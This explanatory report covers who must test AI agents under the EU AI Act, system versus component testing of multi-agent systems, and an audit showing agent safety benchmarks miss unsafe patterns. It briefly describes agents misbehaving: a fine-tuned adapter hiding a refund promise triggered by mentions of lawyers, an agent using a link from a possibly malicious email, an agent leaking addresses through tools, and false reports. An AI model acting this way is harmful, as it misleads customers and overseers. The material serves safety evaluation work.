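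Suppliers arrange these evaluations and normally pay for them. The code also asks suppliers to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Builders of high-risk systems are responsible for testing them.

The supplier's evaluations concern large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so they do not cover wrong refunds by the shop's agent. An agent that answers customers and pays small refunds would generally not count as high-risk, so the Act does not require the shop to test it either.

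Fine-tuning would not normally change this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a supplier's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Training an adapter on 20,000 conversations takes far less. The Act therefore does not require either company to discover that the adapter promises late refunds to customers who mention lawyers, although other laws may require the shop to honour such a promise.

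### When supplier and builder rely on each other

Kennedy and colleagues call the result of such divisions a "responsibility gap". Most people who can run expert evaluations at scale work for the AI labs. Companies that build on the labs' models may be unable or unwilling to do their own advanced testing, and may trust that the model is already safe enough.

Suppose the supplier tests its model in chat and finds that it refuses nearly all requests for other people's personal data. The shop sees this result and tests only whether refunds are correct. The shop then gives the model access to its customer database, where the model may look up an address that it would have refused to give in chat. The model passed both companies' tests, but neither company tested whether it refuses these requests when it can use the shop's tools.

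The shop can avoid this by asking the supplier for the conditions of each test, including the system prompt, the tools and whether safeguards were on. It can then test whatever is different in its own product. The supplier may not share these details. The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to tell builders about a model's capabilities and limits, but the Act's minimum list of information does not include evaluation results.

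A large buyer can write testing rights into its contract. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, for example, includes rights for government evaluations, according to FedScoop. A small buyer usually lacks that bargaining power and may have to repeat some of the supplier's tests.

Richard and colleagues recommend making someone responsible for each uncertainty that remains after testing, and setting conditions under which the evidence expires. For the shop, one such condition would be an update to the supplier's model.

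### Whether to test the system or its components

Researchers disagree about how useful component tests are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, advises organisations to "test the system, not its components". Its main reason is that agents that are each safe may not form a safe system. Some failures develop only over many rounds of interaction, so single questions cannot reveal them.

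They recommend that testers assemble the agents as they will run in deployment, start in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and add complexity gradually. They also recommend injecting faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, to see whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds another proof that safe agents can form an unsafe system. But it also shows that testing the whole is no easy escape, because a system of agents is mathematically just a bigger agent, with the same obstacles to verification. If there are strict limits on each agent, a tester can settle whether a system is safe on a given input by watching it for

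*N*ⁿ steps

where *n* is the number of agents and *N* depends on the limits. Even if *N* were only 1,000, three agents would need a billion steps.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge similar practical problems. Agents and the links between them may change during deployment, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The number of possible states grows so quickly that testers use simplified simulations, which may differ greatly from real use. Testing the whole system is the right goal, but a feasible test may cover only a small part of what the system can do.

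*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) shows that testing agents one at a time can be enough under certain conditions. A tester checks each new agent against a fixed set of reference agents. The paper represents agents as points, and a group of agents is safe together if no two points are more than a set distance apart.

Suppose the points lie on a line and the limit is 1. With one reference point at 0, new agents at −0.8 and 0.8 both pass, but they are 1.6 apart, so they are unsafe together. With reference points at −0.5 and 0.5, only agents between those two points pass, and any two of them are safe together. With this stricter reference set, testing each agent singly is enough, but developers can build only half the range of agents.

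The shop could use the same idea for updates to its agent's memory. If the reference set includes a memory that lists the flatmate as a delivery contact, the update that lets contacts change the refund bank account fails when tested alone. This works only if someone thinks to include such a memory.

Researchers who defend component tests want them used alongside tests of the whole system, and Xiao and colleagues call the two levels complementary. Their best reason for testing components is diagnosis. Testers cannot tell from an agent's false report alone whether the model or the scaffold is at fault, but they can find out by varying one while keeping the other fixed.

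Component tests also make comparisons easier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the results of tests involving people depend on the testers' expertise and mood. It cites a study of planning biological attacks in which participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. A fixed set of questions avoids that source of variation, although it provides less information about real use.

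The two groups disagree partly because they are considering different decisions. Reid and colleagues focus on whether a system is fit to deploy, while Xiao and colleagues also want to know which part to repair. For the decision to launch, the argument for testing the whole system is stronger, because no set of component results can rule out an integration flaw unless the components meet strict conditions like those in the example. After a failure, the shop needs component tests to choose the right repair.

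### What agent benchmarks leave out

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited three safety benchmarks for agents that use tools and found that the benchmarks left more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns untested.

They first turned the cases in each benchmark into short safety rules, such as a requirement to confirm a recipient before sending money. They kept a small set of rules that together prevented the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark's cases. A language model then generated 500 new cases for each of four environments per benchmark, such as email or travel. Chen and colleagues added the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time and removed each new case once the agent handled it safely. The uncovered rate is

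cases still unsafe after all the rules ÷ all generated cases

In one generated case, the user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious one. Like most of the generated cases, this one did not require a malicious user.

The table gives the range of uncovered rates across the four environments.

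| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

The results behind the headline figure of 20% vary widely, and every AgentHarm result was below 20%. These three models are also old. A newer one, GPT-5, did better, with an uncovered rate between 7% and 13% in five environments from Agent-SafetyBench.

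The rates are shares of cases that a model generated specifically to find failures, not shares of all possible unsafe patterns, which nobody can count. A case can also remain unsafe when the benchmark covered the problem but the agent ignored a relevant rule. The main judge model was about 91.5% accurate in earlier tests, so judging errors could account for much of GPT-5's low rate. They are unlikely to explain rates above 50%, and a different judge gave similar results in the four environments where Chen and colleagues tried it.

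The audit weakens the case for relying on a test just because it covers the whole agent. All three benchmarks test agents with tools, yet agents protected by rules from those benchmarks still failed in new situations with the same tools. The shop could audit its own tests in a similar way by generating new customer requests that involve the same tools and adding the ones its agent handles unsafely to the tests.
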